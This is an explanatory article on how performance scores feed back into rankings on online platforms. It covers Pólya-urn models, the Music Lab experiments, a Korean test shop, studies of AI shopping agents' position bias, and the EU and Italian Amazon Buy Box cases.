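# Feedback loops in ranking systems when the platform adjusts the scores

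## How a performance score can raise itself

Online platforms offer far more options than any user could look through, so they rank them. Shops rank sellers, taxi apps rank drivers, music services rank songs, advertising systems rank adverts, and leaderboards rank AI models. They usually rank by a *performance score*, which the platform computes from records of past results such as sales, ratings, clicks or the share of calls a driver accepts. These scores help buyers who cannot inspect quality for themselves. But the platform also uses the score to decide who gets the next customer, and that customer produces the next record, so the score partly measures its own earlier effects.

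Researchers call this a feedback loop. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes it in recommender systems, where users' choices shape the system's training data and the trained system then influences what users choose. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) makes the same point about shops, where past clicks, ratings and purchases "are not passive records" because they affect future exposure. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the seller at the top may well deserve the place. The effect depends largely on how strongly past selection influences later selection, and on what the platform does to the score in between. Both factors matter on Amazon's marketplace, in taxi dispatch at South Korea's Kakao Mobility and on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes.

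### The four steps

The platform first computes a score from the records it holds. It then uses the score for *selection*, which can mean showing a seller on the first page, recommending a song, sending a taxi or making one seller's offer the default. Selection brings *exposure*, the number of times the platform shows the item to buyers or users. Some of them buy, click or leave a review. The platform records the results and computes a new score from them, and the cycle repeats.

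The weak point is the third step, because the platform learns little or nothing about what it did not select. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) describes this with a simple model of a ranked list, in which each position has its own probability that a user examines the item there, and that probability is zero below a cut-off position. An item without clicks may be irrelevant, or nobody may have looked at it, and the click record alone doesn't show which. Hiring software has the same problem, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), because it gets feedback only on the people the employer hired.

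A platform can change this cycle even if no seller changes their behaviour. It decides what to count, such as total sales or sales per view, and how much weight to give each measure. It decides which sellers each rule applies to. If it exempts some sellers from the late-delivery rule, late parcels hurt only the others. It can also correct scores afterwards, by deleting reviews it thinks are fake or by estimating how many clicks an item would have drawn from a better position. Any such decision is a *metric adjustment*, and a seller whose score gains from one is a *favoured seller*, whether or not the platform intended it. *Self-preferencing* means that a platform gives better treatment to its own products or to sellers who buy its other services.

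### Reinforcing and damping loops

In a *reinforcing loop*, more selection raises the score, which leads to more selection, while in a *damping loop*, more selection lowers the score. Advertising platforms create damping deliberately when they pace an advert's budget over the day, so an advert that ran too often in the morning gets a lower score in the afternoon. Damping can also be unintended. A small seller whose orders suddenly double may run out of stock or post parcels late, which lowers their ratings.

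Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, argues that all dynamics come from these two types of loop, though a real system may contain thousands of them. Which type dominates can change over time. In Sterman's example of a new product, word of mouth drives sales at first, as each buyer recruits more buyers. But every sale also leaves fewer people who have not yet bought. Adoption peaks when the second effect overtakes the first, and then slows. Predicting whether a leader will take everything therefore requires knowing how strong the reinforcing loop is and what pushes against it.

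### An illustration with two equal sellers

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no real market. Sellers A and B are equally good. A's *odds* of selection are A's chance divided by B's, so odds of 1 mean an even split, and A's share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. In each round the odds follow the rule

new odds = w × (last round's odds)^γ

starting from 1. The weight w stands for a metric adjustment, and w = 1.1 gives A a ten per cent advantage in every round. The exponent γ is the *loop strength*: how strongly a lead in past selection carries into the next round.

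With γ = 0, earlier rounds have no influence. A's odds are 1.1 in every round, a share of 52.4%, which is the direct effect of the adjustment without a feedback loop. With γ = 0.5, the odds rise for a few rounds and settle at 1.21, a share of 54.8%. With γ = 1, the odds multiply by 1.1 each round, so A has 72% after ten rounds and keeps gaining. With γ = 1.2, A's share is about 92% after ten rounds.

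Logarithms show why. They turn the rule into a sum:

log(new odds) = log w + γ × log(last odds)

The log odds start at zero. After one round they equal log w, after two rounds log w × (1 + γ), and after three log w × (1 + γ + γ²). Each round multiplies the previous log odds by γ and adds log w. When γ is between 0 and 1, the series 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the log odds approach log w × 1/(1 − γ). With a ten per cent advantage (w = 1.1), the long-run odds are 1.1² = 1.21 at γ = 0.5 and 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 the series grows without limit, and above 1 the contribution from each earlier round also grows.

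Suppose the platform removes the adjustment after ten rounds by setting w back to 1. Each later round multiplies the log odds by γ. The lead shrinks if γ is below 1, stays constant if γ equals 1, and keeps growing if γ is above 1, even though the platform now treats both sellers alike.

| Loop strength γ | A's share after ten rounds at w = 1.1 | A's share if w stays at 1.1 for good | A's share ten rounds after w returns to 1 |
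|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 65.0% | 72.2% | 55.4% |
| 1 | 72.2% | approaches 100% | 72.2% |
| 1.2 | 92.2% | approaches 100% | over 99.9% |

In the row for 0.9, A's lead eventually disappears once its cause has gone, so the loop is harmless in theory. But the lead is still visible ten rounds later, which is most of a year if a round is a month.

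In a damping loop, γ is negative. At γ = −0.5, the multiplier is two thirds and A's share settles at 51.6%, below the 52.4% that the adjustment would produce with no loop.

The platform partly determines the loop strength, γ. If a 1% rise in A's odds of selection raises its recorded sales relative to B's by a%, a 1% rise in relative sales raises its relative score by b%, and a 1% rise in relative score raises its odds of selection by c%, then γ = a × b × c. When a and c are both 1, γ equals b, the weight of the sales record in the score. Raising b from 0.5 to 1 then turns a lead that stops growing at 54.8% into one that never stops growing, even though the platform has favoured no seller by name. An exemption for one seller changes w, while a change to the general formula can change γ and may look neutral on paper.

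### When every past sale counts

In the example, only the last round matters, but many scores count everything since the seller joined. The Pólya urn, a mathematical model about a century old, describes that case. An urn starts with one ball for A and one for B. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. If each draw is a sale and the number of balls is the score, a seller's chance of making the next sale equals their share of all past sales.

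Although A and B are identical here, they do not end up equal. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classic result that A's share of the balls settles to a fixed value, but that value is random. If each seller starts with one ball, the value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so in half of all runs one of two equally good sellers ends with more than three quarters of the sales. Chance has most of its effect in the early sales. If both sellers start with 100 past sales instead of one, each seller's final share will nearly always be within about seven percentage points of half.

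If the platform adjusts the metric in A's favor, chance no longer decides the winner. For example, if each sale by A adds 1.1 to A's score while each sale by B adds 1, Pemantle's theorem for this urn implies that A's score grows in proportion to B's score raised to the power 1.1. A's share of the total therefore approaches 1, but slowly. If the constant of proportionality is 1 (early luck actually determines it), A has about 2,000 points when B has 1,000, and about four million when B has a million, which is still only 80% of the total.

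Withdrawing the adjustment does not bring the shares back together, because the old records stay in the total and continue to influence new customers. If the scores are 720 and 280 when equal treatment begins, then under the same theory A's final share is 72% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points.

Ensign and colleagues used this urn to study police patrols. In their model, one officer goes each day to one of two areas, with a probability set by the crimes on record there, and the crimes the officer discovers are added to the records. If both areas have the same crime rate, the software settles on an arbitrary split that doesn't reflect their equal rates. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the second area, with probability 1, although a fair division would send the officer there 52.4% of the time. The ratio of the rates is 1.1, as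 in the illustration above, but here the difference is real, so a loop can start from a deserved lead and greatly exaggerate it.

The runaway feedback stops, though some distortion remains, once the platform, or the police force, also counts something that does not depend on selection. Ensign and colleagues add crimes that residents report, which enter the records wherever the officer is. If residents report at the true rates, and reports get a tenth of the weight and discoveries the rest, then under their formula, the officer goes to the second area about 62% of the time. With equal weights, the figure is about 54%.

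Pemantle describes an even starker contrast, the Friedman urn, in which each draw also adds balls of the colour that was not drawn. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the shares eventually return to one half. But by the growth rates in the same survey, halving a gap between the shares would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. A platform can use long-run theorems to see which way the shares are heading, but they may be no use for predicting the next five years.

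*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) studies a version of the urn in which the strength of the loop can vary. Each product wins the next customer with probability proportional to its past sales raised to a power p. For p below 1 the shares even out, p = 1 is the Pólya urn, and for p above 1 one product eventually makes every further sale. Which product wins that monopoly depends on early chance, and Pemantle notes that it can be an inferior technology. At p = 0.25, a product that starts with a clear lead will certainly lose it at some point, but the wait grows with the cube of the initial sales, so a market that starts with 1,000 sales may need something like a billion more.

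### How strong the loop is outside the models

Measuring a feedback loop requires assigning success at random and observing what follows. Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues did this on four websites, and Healy (2014) describes their experiments in detail in *success breeds success up to a point*. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they picked 200 new projects without any funding and donated to a random half. Later, 70% of the projects they had donated to found at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The average number of later donations was 2.49 with the initial gift and 1.11 without it. The gap lasted through the observation period on all four sites, though the effect was weaker on the petition site.

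They also varied the number of initial donors. Among projects with no gift, 32% attracted a later donor, against 74% after a gift from one donor and 87% after gifts from four. The increase from 74% to 87% was too small to be statistically significant. Healy, like van de Rijt and colleagues, takes this as a sign that an advantage reinforces itself only up to a point, which would put γ below 1. But the measure records only whether a project found another donor, so the percentage cannot rise much beyond 87, however strong the loop is.

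Other settings suggest weaker loops. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, a replication with online petitions, found that more early signatures did bring more later ones, but the effect was small. In *Search and Information Frictions on Global E-Commerce Platforms*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen new exporters on AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace for foreign buyers, an initial boost in demand. They found that accumulated sales could make a seller more visible, but that the huge number of sellers undermined the loop, presumably because a few more sales barely change a seller's rank among so many. These studies don't provide a single value of γ for online platforms, and there is no reason to expect one, since each platform uses its own formula.

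### Better sellers and practised sellers

Suppose an outsider sees only that A's share rose from 50% to 72%. A loop with γ = 1 and a small push would produce that rise. But A may have been better all along and buyers took ten rounds to find out, or A may have started no better than B and improved with practice. These two rival explanations matter for any growing lead, because a platform that "corrects" a lead the seller earned makes its ranking worse.

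The quality explanation is hard to rule out from records. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) compares the Pólya urn with a world without a feedback loop, in which each seller has a fixed appeal p, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and wins each sale with that probability. The two worlds produce every possible sequence of sales with the same frequency, so no statistical test on such sequences can distinguish between them. For example, the sequence A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 in the urn. In the world of fixed appeal, its probability is the average of p²(1 − p) over all values of p, which is also 1/12.

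They then prove that every model that explains lasting differences by fixed hidden traits has a counterpart that explains them by reinforcement and generates identical data. One of their examples is an influential model of scientific careers in which each scientist has a constant talent for writing papers that others cite. In its counterpart, talent plays no role, and each new paper's expected success depends on the average success of the scientist's earlier ones. The two models fit the records of 2,908 scientists equally well. A sales history alone therefore cannot show whether a lead came from quality or from a loop. Random interventions like the Kickstarter gifts avoid this problem because the recipients cannot have been better on average beforehand.

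Some direct evidence indicates that a market leader can hold a stronger position than its quality justifies. In *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms*, Jin and Sun (2025) studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform and found that fewer than 1% of new sellers with verified identities grew into successful small or medium-sized businesses. Yet in the search sessions they analysed, consumers preferred the newcomers' products to those of established sellers, and showing newcomers slightly more often raised the overall rate of purchase. If the established sellers had led on quality alone, showing them less should have reduced sales.

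Learning also creates a loop, but one in which the product or service really does improve. Sterman lists the learning curve among the reinforcing loops. Experience lowers costs and prices, which brings more sales and so more experience. In *Learning and Information Design on an Auction Platform*, Higbee (2024) found that as new sellers of children's toys on eBay gained experience, they set lower reserve prices (the least they will accept) and earned more. In another version of the paper, Higbee reports that the sellers who stayed on the platform had done better in their first auctions than those who soon gave up. Part of the apparent value of experience therefore comes from weaker sellers leaving, and simple comparisons cannot measure how much.

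Workers in online labour markets gain practice and a public record at the same time. *Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) finds that new workers bid low to win their first jobs and raise their bids once they have experience and public reviews, and that employers value both. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, came closer to separating the two effects by hiring 952 randomly selected workers on such a market and giving some a detailed public evaluation and others a coarse one. Being hired substantially improved a worker's later employment, which could reflect practice, a better record or both. Workers with detailed evaluations saw a further substantial gain, which must have come from what later employers could read about them, since they had no more practice than those with coarse evaluations.

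## Experiments on how far rank alone changes what people and AI agents choose

A reinforcing loop occurs only if buyers respond to rank. If shoppers found the product they liked best wherever a platform put it, a better position would bring no extra sales. The factor a in γ = a × b × c would be zero, making the loop strength zero too. Sales records from a real shop are a poor guide to this response because products that buyers like tend to rank high anyway. Experimenters instead move the same product to a different position, or let separate groups of people choose from the same list.

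### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, chose songs to listen to, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it. The site randomly assigned participants to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while participants in a world also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

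Music Lab had eight separate histories with the same songs and the same kind of listener, so researchers could check whether a hit in one was also a hit in the others. They can't do this in a real market, which has only one history. The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where listeners didn't know what others had chosen.

The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, in a new random order for each participant, so the download count was the only sign of popularity. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column sorted from most to least downloaded. The independent group also saw a single column, but in random order and without counts.

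Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal market shares and close to 1 if one song takes everything. In both versions of the experiment, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and the sorted list produced more inequality than the grid. They measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's market shares in two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the gap between the halves. Success varied more between worlds than between the halves, especially with the sorted list.

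In Music Lab, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market share, since a good song could become either a huge hit or a moderate one. Songs in the middle varied most in rank. The Pólya urn produces random winners among equal sellers, and Music Lab shows something similar among songs of unequal quality, within the limits set by quality.

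Participants in a world with strong influence also appear to agree more about music. An observer who saw only that world could easily explain its hits afterwards, and could not know that participants in another world had picked different ones.

The sorted list tells a visitor that others liked the top song and also puts that song where the visitor looks first, which makes the result harder to interpret. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) addresses this problem with a similar experiment, in which people and agents built on large language models (LLMs) chose under no influence, weak influence or strong influence. Under strong influence, popularity determined position. With no influence, the order was random, so any preference for early places must have come from position itself. Most of the models had little such preference, and the people had more.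 This suggests that position explains part of the effect of a sorted list on people and less of its effect on models. However, the paper does not rule out that the models begin to favour early places once they see counts.

### What happened when the counts were false

Music Lab's first two experiments used the songs' true download counts. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), which had 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the counts, so that the most downloaded song appeared with the count of the least downloaded one, the second with the count of the second-last, and so on. Later participants then added real downloads to the false totals.

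This is an almost pure case of metric adjustment, with the weakest songs as the favoured sellers. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, so those that had moved up stayed popular and those that had moved down stayed unpopular. The very best songs, however, recovered their popularity in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between popularity and appeal. Participants downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because many spent their time listening to songs they did not much like.

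If the scores are altered once and later choices are counted accurately, the effect should fade if γ is below 1 and last if γ is 1 or more. The result doesn't fit either case neatly, because the songs differed in quality and the experiment had a limited number of listeners. Some of the songs that kept a false rank might have lost it with another 10,000 listeners.

Van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers one explanation for why the best songs climb back. Many people follow popularity, but a substantial number resist it and choose the best option. Their choices give later people a reason to do the same, so the better option gains ground until it leads.

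Whether a better option can overtake a more popular one depends on how people follow popularity, as well as on how many do. Suppose the better of two options has 20% of past choices, and 10% of each new generation ignore popularity and choose it. If the other 90% choose each option in proportion to its share in the previous generation, the better option's share rises to 28%, then 35%, 42%, 48% and 53%, so it leads after five generations. If the other 90% all choose whichever option is in first place, the better option gets 10% every time and never leads. It would take the lead only if a majority ignored popularity.

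The resisters must also come across the better option. This was easier in Music Lab because it offered only 48 songs. In a shop with thousands of products, few visitors see a good item on page nine, so few can start its recovery.

### A dearer product at the top of a Korean test shop

In June 2026, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition authority, published an experiment on how shoppers respond to rank. It had already pursued the platforms Naver and Coupang over their search rankings, and it wanted evidence of how such rankings affect buyers. According to BKL's *KFTC Publishes Study on Algorithmic Self-Preferencing* (2026), a law firm's summary, the commission built a simulated online shop and recruited 3,072 people who had shopped online before. In the first session, they saw ordinary search results. In the second, the shop put its own product at the top, at a price 10%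 higher than competing products, and kept everything else the same.

According to Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, the shop's product was a copy of a lower-ranked item. Its share of purchases rose from 1% to 35%, while the share of products that had ranked near the top fell from 52% to 20% (the newspaper mentions a single rival product, but the law firm mentions several). The two changes nearly match, so almost all of the new sales of the shop's product came from the former leaders.

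The product's odds against everything else in the shop rose from 1:99 to 35:65, a factor of about 53. The starting share of 1% is rounded, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 35 to 110. Even the low end of that range is far larger than the 10% advantage in the worked example of two equal sellers. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the product jumped from a low position to the very top. A seller who moves from third place to second should expect a much smaller gain.

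The browsing records help explain the size of the effect. The top five products accounted for 51.7% of purchases, and the first page for 94.6%. About three quarters of the shoppers never changed the default order, and 83.8% used no filter. The report's explanation is that people take a search rank as an objective sign of quality or relevance. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people stop looking once they find something acceptable.

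The commission also tested two remedies, this time assigning people at random to four groups. One group saw a label on the shop's own products, one could read an explanation of how the shop ranked products, one had both and one had neither. The label backfired, raising purchases of the shop's own product by about another 4.5 percentage points, and people who saw it searched less. Perhaps they read it as a recommendation.

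Only 10.7% of shoppers opened the explanation. Among those who did, purchases of the favoured product were about 18.4 points lower. The explanation may not have caused this difference, because people who open such notices may be careful shoppers who would have avoided the more expensive product anyway. Even if it caused the whole difference, it would have lowered purchases across all shoppers by only about two points (10.7% of 18.4), compared with an increase of 34 points.

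The evidence for the 34-point rise is weaker than the evidence for the label result. According to the law firm, the random groups differed in what the shop told them, while the ranking changed between the first session and the second. The same people had therefore already shopped once when they saw the new ranking, and some might have chosen differently the second time anyway. It is hard to believe that this explains a rise from 1% to 35%, but it could account for a few points of it. As BKL notes, the study does not state the commission's formal legal position.

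### AI agents that shop for people

An AI shopping agent uses a language model to read a shop's offers and buy something for a user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether rank affects the choices of these agents, which do not get tired of scrolling. Their mock shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. They took listings from Amazon in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each category. Across these versions, they shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and added badges such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Each agent looked at a screenshot and picked one product for "a typical person".

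They estimated how much each feature mattered from roughly 3,800 to 4,000 choices per AI model. Their statistical model gives each product a utility, which is the sum of terms for its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. The chance that a product is chosen is proportional to e raised to its utility, so a term t multiplies the product's odds against any other product on the page by e^t. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the term for the top row is 1.224, so moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplies its odds by e^1.224, or about 3.4.

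The table shows how a single change affects a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. Allouah and colleagues give the figures for badges and ratings, and the rest follow from their estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
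| Gains a "Sponsored" badge | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price rises by 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

All three models favoured the top row, but in different columns. If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each position would get 12.5% of the choices. By these estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it only 11% of the time, and the product to its right 27%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would favour the third column. A platform that serves several kinds of agent therefore has no single best slot to give away or sell.

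After moving to the top row, a seller could roughly double its price without being chosen less often by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini responded far more to "Overall Pick", a badge that the platform awards. Badges give a platform another way to favour a seller, and with some agents they have a stronger effect than position.

The "Sponsored" badge made every model less likely to choose a product, but on a real site a paid advert usually gets a better position too. With both effects combined, a sponsored place in the top row would still multiply the odds of being chosen by about 3.0 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.2 with GPT-4.1, but by only 1.08 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

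The researchers then tried to remove the position effect. They replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, as an agent might receive it through a direct connection to the shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When the researchers also told them to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained.

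#### Order in other tests, and in newer models

Other experiments find effects of very different sizes. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products gave them little other basis for choosing. If they chose between two products, as the description of the method implies, 56.3% is a modest preference, with odds of about 1.3 to 1. For models that responded to price, a price difference of at most 3.2% offset this preference. The difference needed was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that hardly responded to price. When the agents saw images, they chose by position almost every time.

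A doubling of price is much larger than a 3.2% price difference. Images may explain some of the gap, but Allouah and colleagues also found strong effects in their text-only list. The number of options probably matters too, because an agent comparing two headphones has less to overlook than one looking at eight products on a page. A real search returns far more than eight.

Offers in a negotiation can be ordered by when they arrive. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search, ask questions and negotiate with businesses' agents. All the models tested had a strong bias towards the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. If this holds in real markets, a platform could favour a business by passing customers' requests to it slightly earlier, and this would not appear in any ranked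 list.

Whether newer models are less biased depends on the kind of mistake. They were better at comparing numbers when Allouah and colleagues tested them on products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. When one product was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. The later GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors.

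Position shows no such trend. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and market shares shifted although no seller or shop had changed anything. The specific numbers come from 2025 models and will soon be out of date, but it will probably remain true that a shop's best positions can change overnight because another company has released a new model.

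Sellers can also adapt to the agents. The researchers gave a second AI the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the rest the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. A seller with such gains might then get more reviews and a higher position without changing the product.

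### From one choice to many rounds

In the Korean experiment and in the mock shop for AI agents, purchases never fed back into the ranking. *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design* (Ma, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways that products can collect ratings. In the "fixed" model, every product collects them at the same rate. In the "responsive" model, customers more often choose products with better past ratings, so those products also collect more new ones. A good product with an unlucky first rating soon recovers in the fixed model, but in the responsive model it may take a long time to attract the customers whose ratings would correct the mistake.

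One-round experiments measure only how buyers respond to rank or reviews, which is one part of the feedback loop. But the estimates for AI agents include the response to review counts, so they can be used to calculate roughly what effect further rounds could have.

In the statistical model, an agent's odds of choosing product A over an otherwise identical product B are

odds = k × (A's reviews ÷ B's reviews)^p

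where k is the effect of A's better position and p is the response to reviews. If k is 1, this is the urn that Oliveira studied. For all three models p is below 1, so equal products in equal positions would even out over time.

Suppose A is always in the top row with B directly below it, and every sale is equally likely to produce a review. The ratio of reviews, R, stops changing when it equals the odds of the next sale, so R = k × R^p, which gives R = k^(1/(1 − p)). This is the formula for the two sellers in the worked example, with k as the weight w and p as the loop strength γ.

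| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the top row in one round (k) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Response to reviews (p) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Long-run sales of A for each sale of B | 8 | 55 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks like the agent that would distort a market most in a single round, but GPT-4.1 would distort it far more over many rounds because it gives more weight to reviews and so carries more of each lead into the next round. The ratio of 55 is sensitive to p, and changing p by one standard error moves it to 38 or 85. The calculation also assumes that a single model does all the buying and that its response to reviews stays the same at ratios well beyond those in the experiment. If the total includes many old reviews, the ratio would take a long time to reach 55.

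If the platform gave both products equal positions, the lead would slowly shrink, since p is below 1. But many platforms give the top row to whichever product has sold more. An early lead, even an accidental one, then puts a product in the top row, which keeps it ahead, so either of the two identical products could end up as the permanent leader. Music Lab's sorted list worked the same way.

Star ratings could counteract the advantage of a good position if buyers of a poor product mark it down. By the same estimates, a rating lower by a quarter of a star would cancel the whole benefit of the top row with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 0.13 stars for GPT-4.1 and about 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This damping loop works only if buyers notice that they chose badly. Herald Business reports that the Korean shoppers who bought the more expensive product generally did not see it as a loss,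 and that they were more satisfied and trusted the ranking more than before.

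## Amazon and the sellers exempted from performance measures

In the experiments with shoppers and AI agents, a badly placed product was still on the list, and a patient buyer could find it. When Amazon chooses between sellers, the offers it doesn't choose are much harder to find. Several sellers often offer the same product, such as one model of headphones, and share a single product page. The page shows one seller's offer next to the buttons for buying the item, in a place sellers call the *Buy Box*. Amazon calls this offer the *Featured Offer*. The competing offers are behind a link.

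In Germany and France, between 70% and 90% of Amazon sales from 2017 to 2019 came directly through the Featured Offer, according to the European Commission's competition decision *Cases AT.40462* (2022). The decision gives many figures only as ranges because the exact ones are confidential. Shoppers opened the full list of offers on fewer than one visit in ten. Amazon later replaced that list with a pop-up window, which made little difference.

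A seller has to get through two selections. The first is in search, where the results largely determine which product pages shoppers open. Of the 467 million products listed on Amazon's German site in 2017, 93% sold nothing all year. The second is on the product page, where Amazon chooses among the sellers of that product. It removes sellers who fail its minimum requirements, then an algorithm scores the remaining offers, and the highest-scoring offer becomes the Featured Offer.

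### What sellers gained by paying Amazon to deliver

Sellers can store, pack and post their goods themselves, or pay for *Fulfilment by Amazon* (FBA), in which Amazon does all of this and also handles returns and customer service. Amazon monitors sellers who ship their own orders with measures such as the late shipment rate and the order defect rate, which is the share of orders that lead to bad feedback, a claim or a disputed card payment.

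In December 2021, Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.128 billion in case A528. AGCM (2021), the authority's own summary, states that sellers using FBA were "not subject to the stringent performance indicators" that other sellers faced. Sellers could also attach the Prime badge, which marks offers with the fast, free delivery of Amazon's paid membership programme, only to FBA offers. The badge gave access to events such as Black Friday and Prime Day and made an offer more likely to win the Buy Box.

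The badge was valuable to sellers. Lombardi reports in *The Italian Competition Authority's Decision in the Amazon Logistics Case* that Prime members accounted for 80% to 90% of the value of purchases on Amazon's Italian site in 2019, and that most of what they bought carried the badge. Radic and Manne (2022), who criticize the decision in *Amazon Italy's Efficiency Offense*, list the removal of negative feedback about the sale or delivery among the advantages at issue for FBA sellers.

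The exemption is therefore a metric adjustment with the FBA sellers as the favoured sellers, and a case of self-preferencing.

### A perfect rating that nobody had earned

The Commission investigated Amazon in other countries and looked more closely at the score. Its findings are preliminary, and Amazon disputes them. Sellers who shipped their own orders had to meet criteria before they could compete for the Buy Box, while FBA sellers and Amazon's own shop qualified automatically. From 2015 to spring 2020, the algorithm also assumed a rating of 100% for offers that Amazon delivered. The Commission considered this "likely unjustified".

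Part of the evidence came from a technical error. Customers normally could not rate Amazon's own shop, but the error let them do so in thousands of transactions. They typically gave it between 80% and 100%, and many sellers who shipped for themselves had better ratings. The shop's ratings are weaker evidence about independent sellers using FBA, though both used the same delivery network. Other data suggested that FBA sellers also scored below 100% on other performance measures.

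Assuming a perfect rating favors sellers more than ignoring a fault does. If a platform has no fair rating for a group of sellers, it can leave the rating out of the comparison or use the group's measured average. If the true average was 90%, a rating of 100% gave every offer in the group ten points more than the average would have, including offers from sellers who were worse than average.

In June 2020 Amazon began tracking all offers in the same way, whoever delivers them. The Commission still had concerns about delivery dates. Amazon shows shoppers a later date if it expects a courier to be late, and its criteria changed the dates more for sellers who shipped their own orders than for those using Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA), even under the same conditions.

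### Tracing the loop

The two authorities document most of the links in a possible reinforcing loop. Both found that buying FBA improved a seller's chances in the Buy Box. According to the Commission, Prime eligibility nearly always raised an offer's score. Where FBA offers competed with self-shipped ones, they had a Buy Box share of at least 80%, even when price, seller rating and delivery speed were the same. The link from the Buy Box to sales is equally well documented.

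A share of at least 80% means odds of at least 4 to 1, some of which could result from earlier rounds. With a loop strength γ of 0.5, an advantage of 2 to 1 in each round would produce odds of 4 to 1 in the long run. With no loop, the advantage would have to be 4 to 1. The Commission's figures are consistent with both possibilities.

The comparison also depends on what "the same rating" means. If it used the assumed rating of 100%, a self-shipping seller needed a perfect rating to count as equal, and the real disadvantage was larger than it appears.

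The link from sales back to a higher score is an inference. The published decision redacts the list of factors the algorithm used, so an outsider cannot tell whether past sales were among them. Product reviews don't turn a seller's extra sales into an advantage over other sellers of the same product, because those sellers share a page and its reviews. Customers also rate sellers, and a seller with more sales gets more ratings, but these raise its score only if they are good or if the algorithm uses the number of ratings.

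The Commission did find signs of a slower form of feedback. Its data suggested that Amazon's treatment of self-shipping sellers reduced the growth of their product ranges and their capacity to introduce new products. A seller with fewer products has fewer pages on which to win a Buy Box. According to the Commission, a favoured FBA seller could also win at a higher price than it would have needed to offer under equal treatment.

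The exemption probably also removed a damping loop for FBA sellers alone, though neither authority describes it in these terms. Late parcels after a surge in orders still lowered the score of a seller who shipped its own orders. If an FBA seller's orders doubled, just as many parcels could be late in Amazon's warehouse, but they did not count against the seller, and its rating stayed at 100% however many orders it won.

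#### A loop around the delivery service

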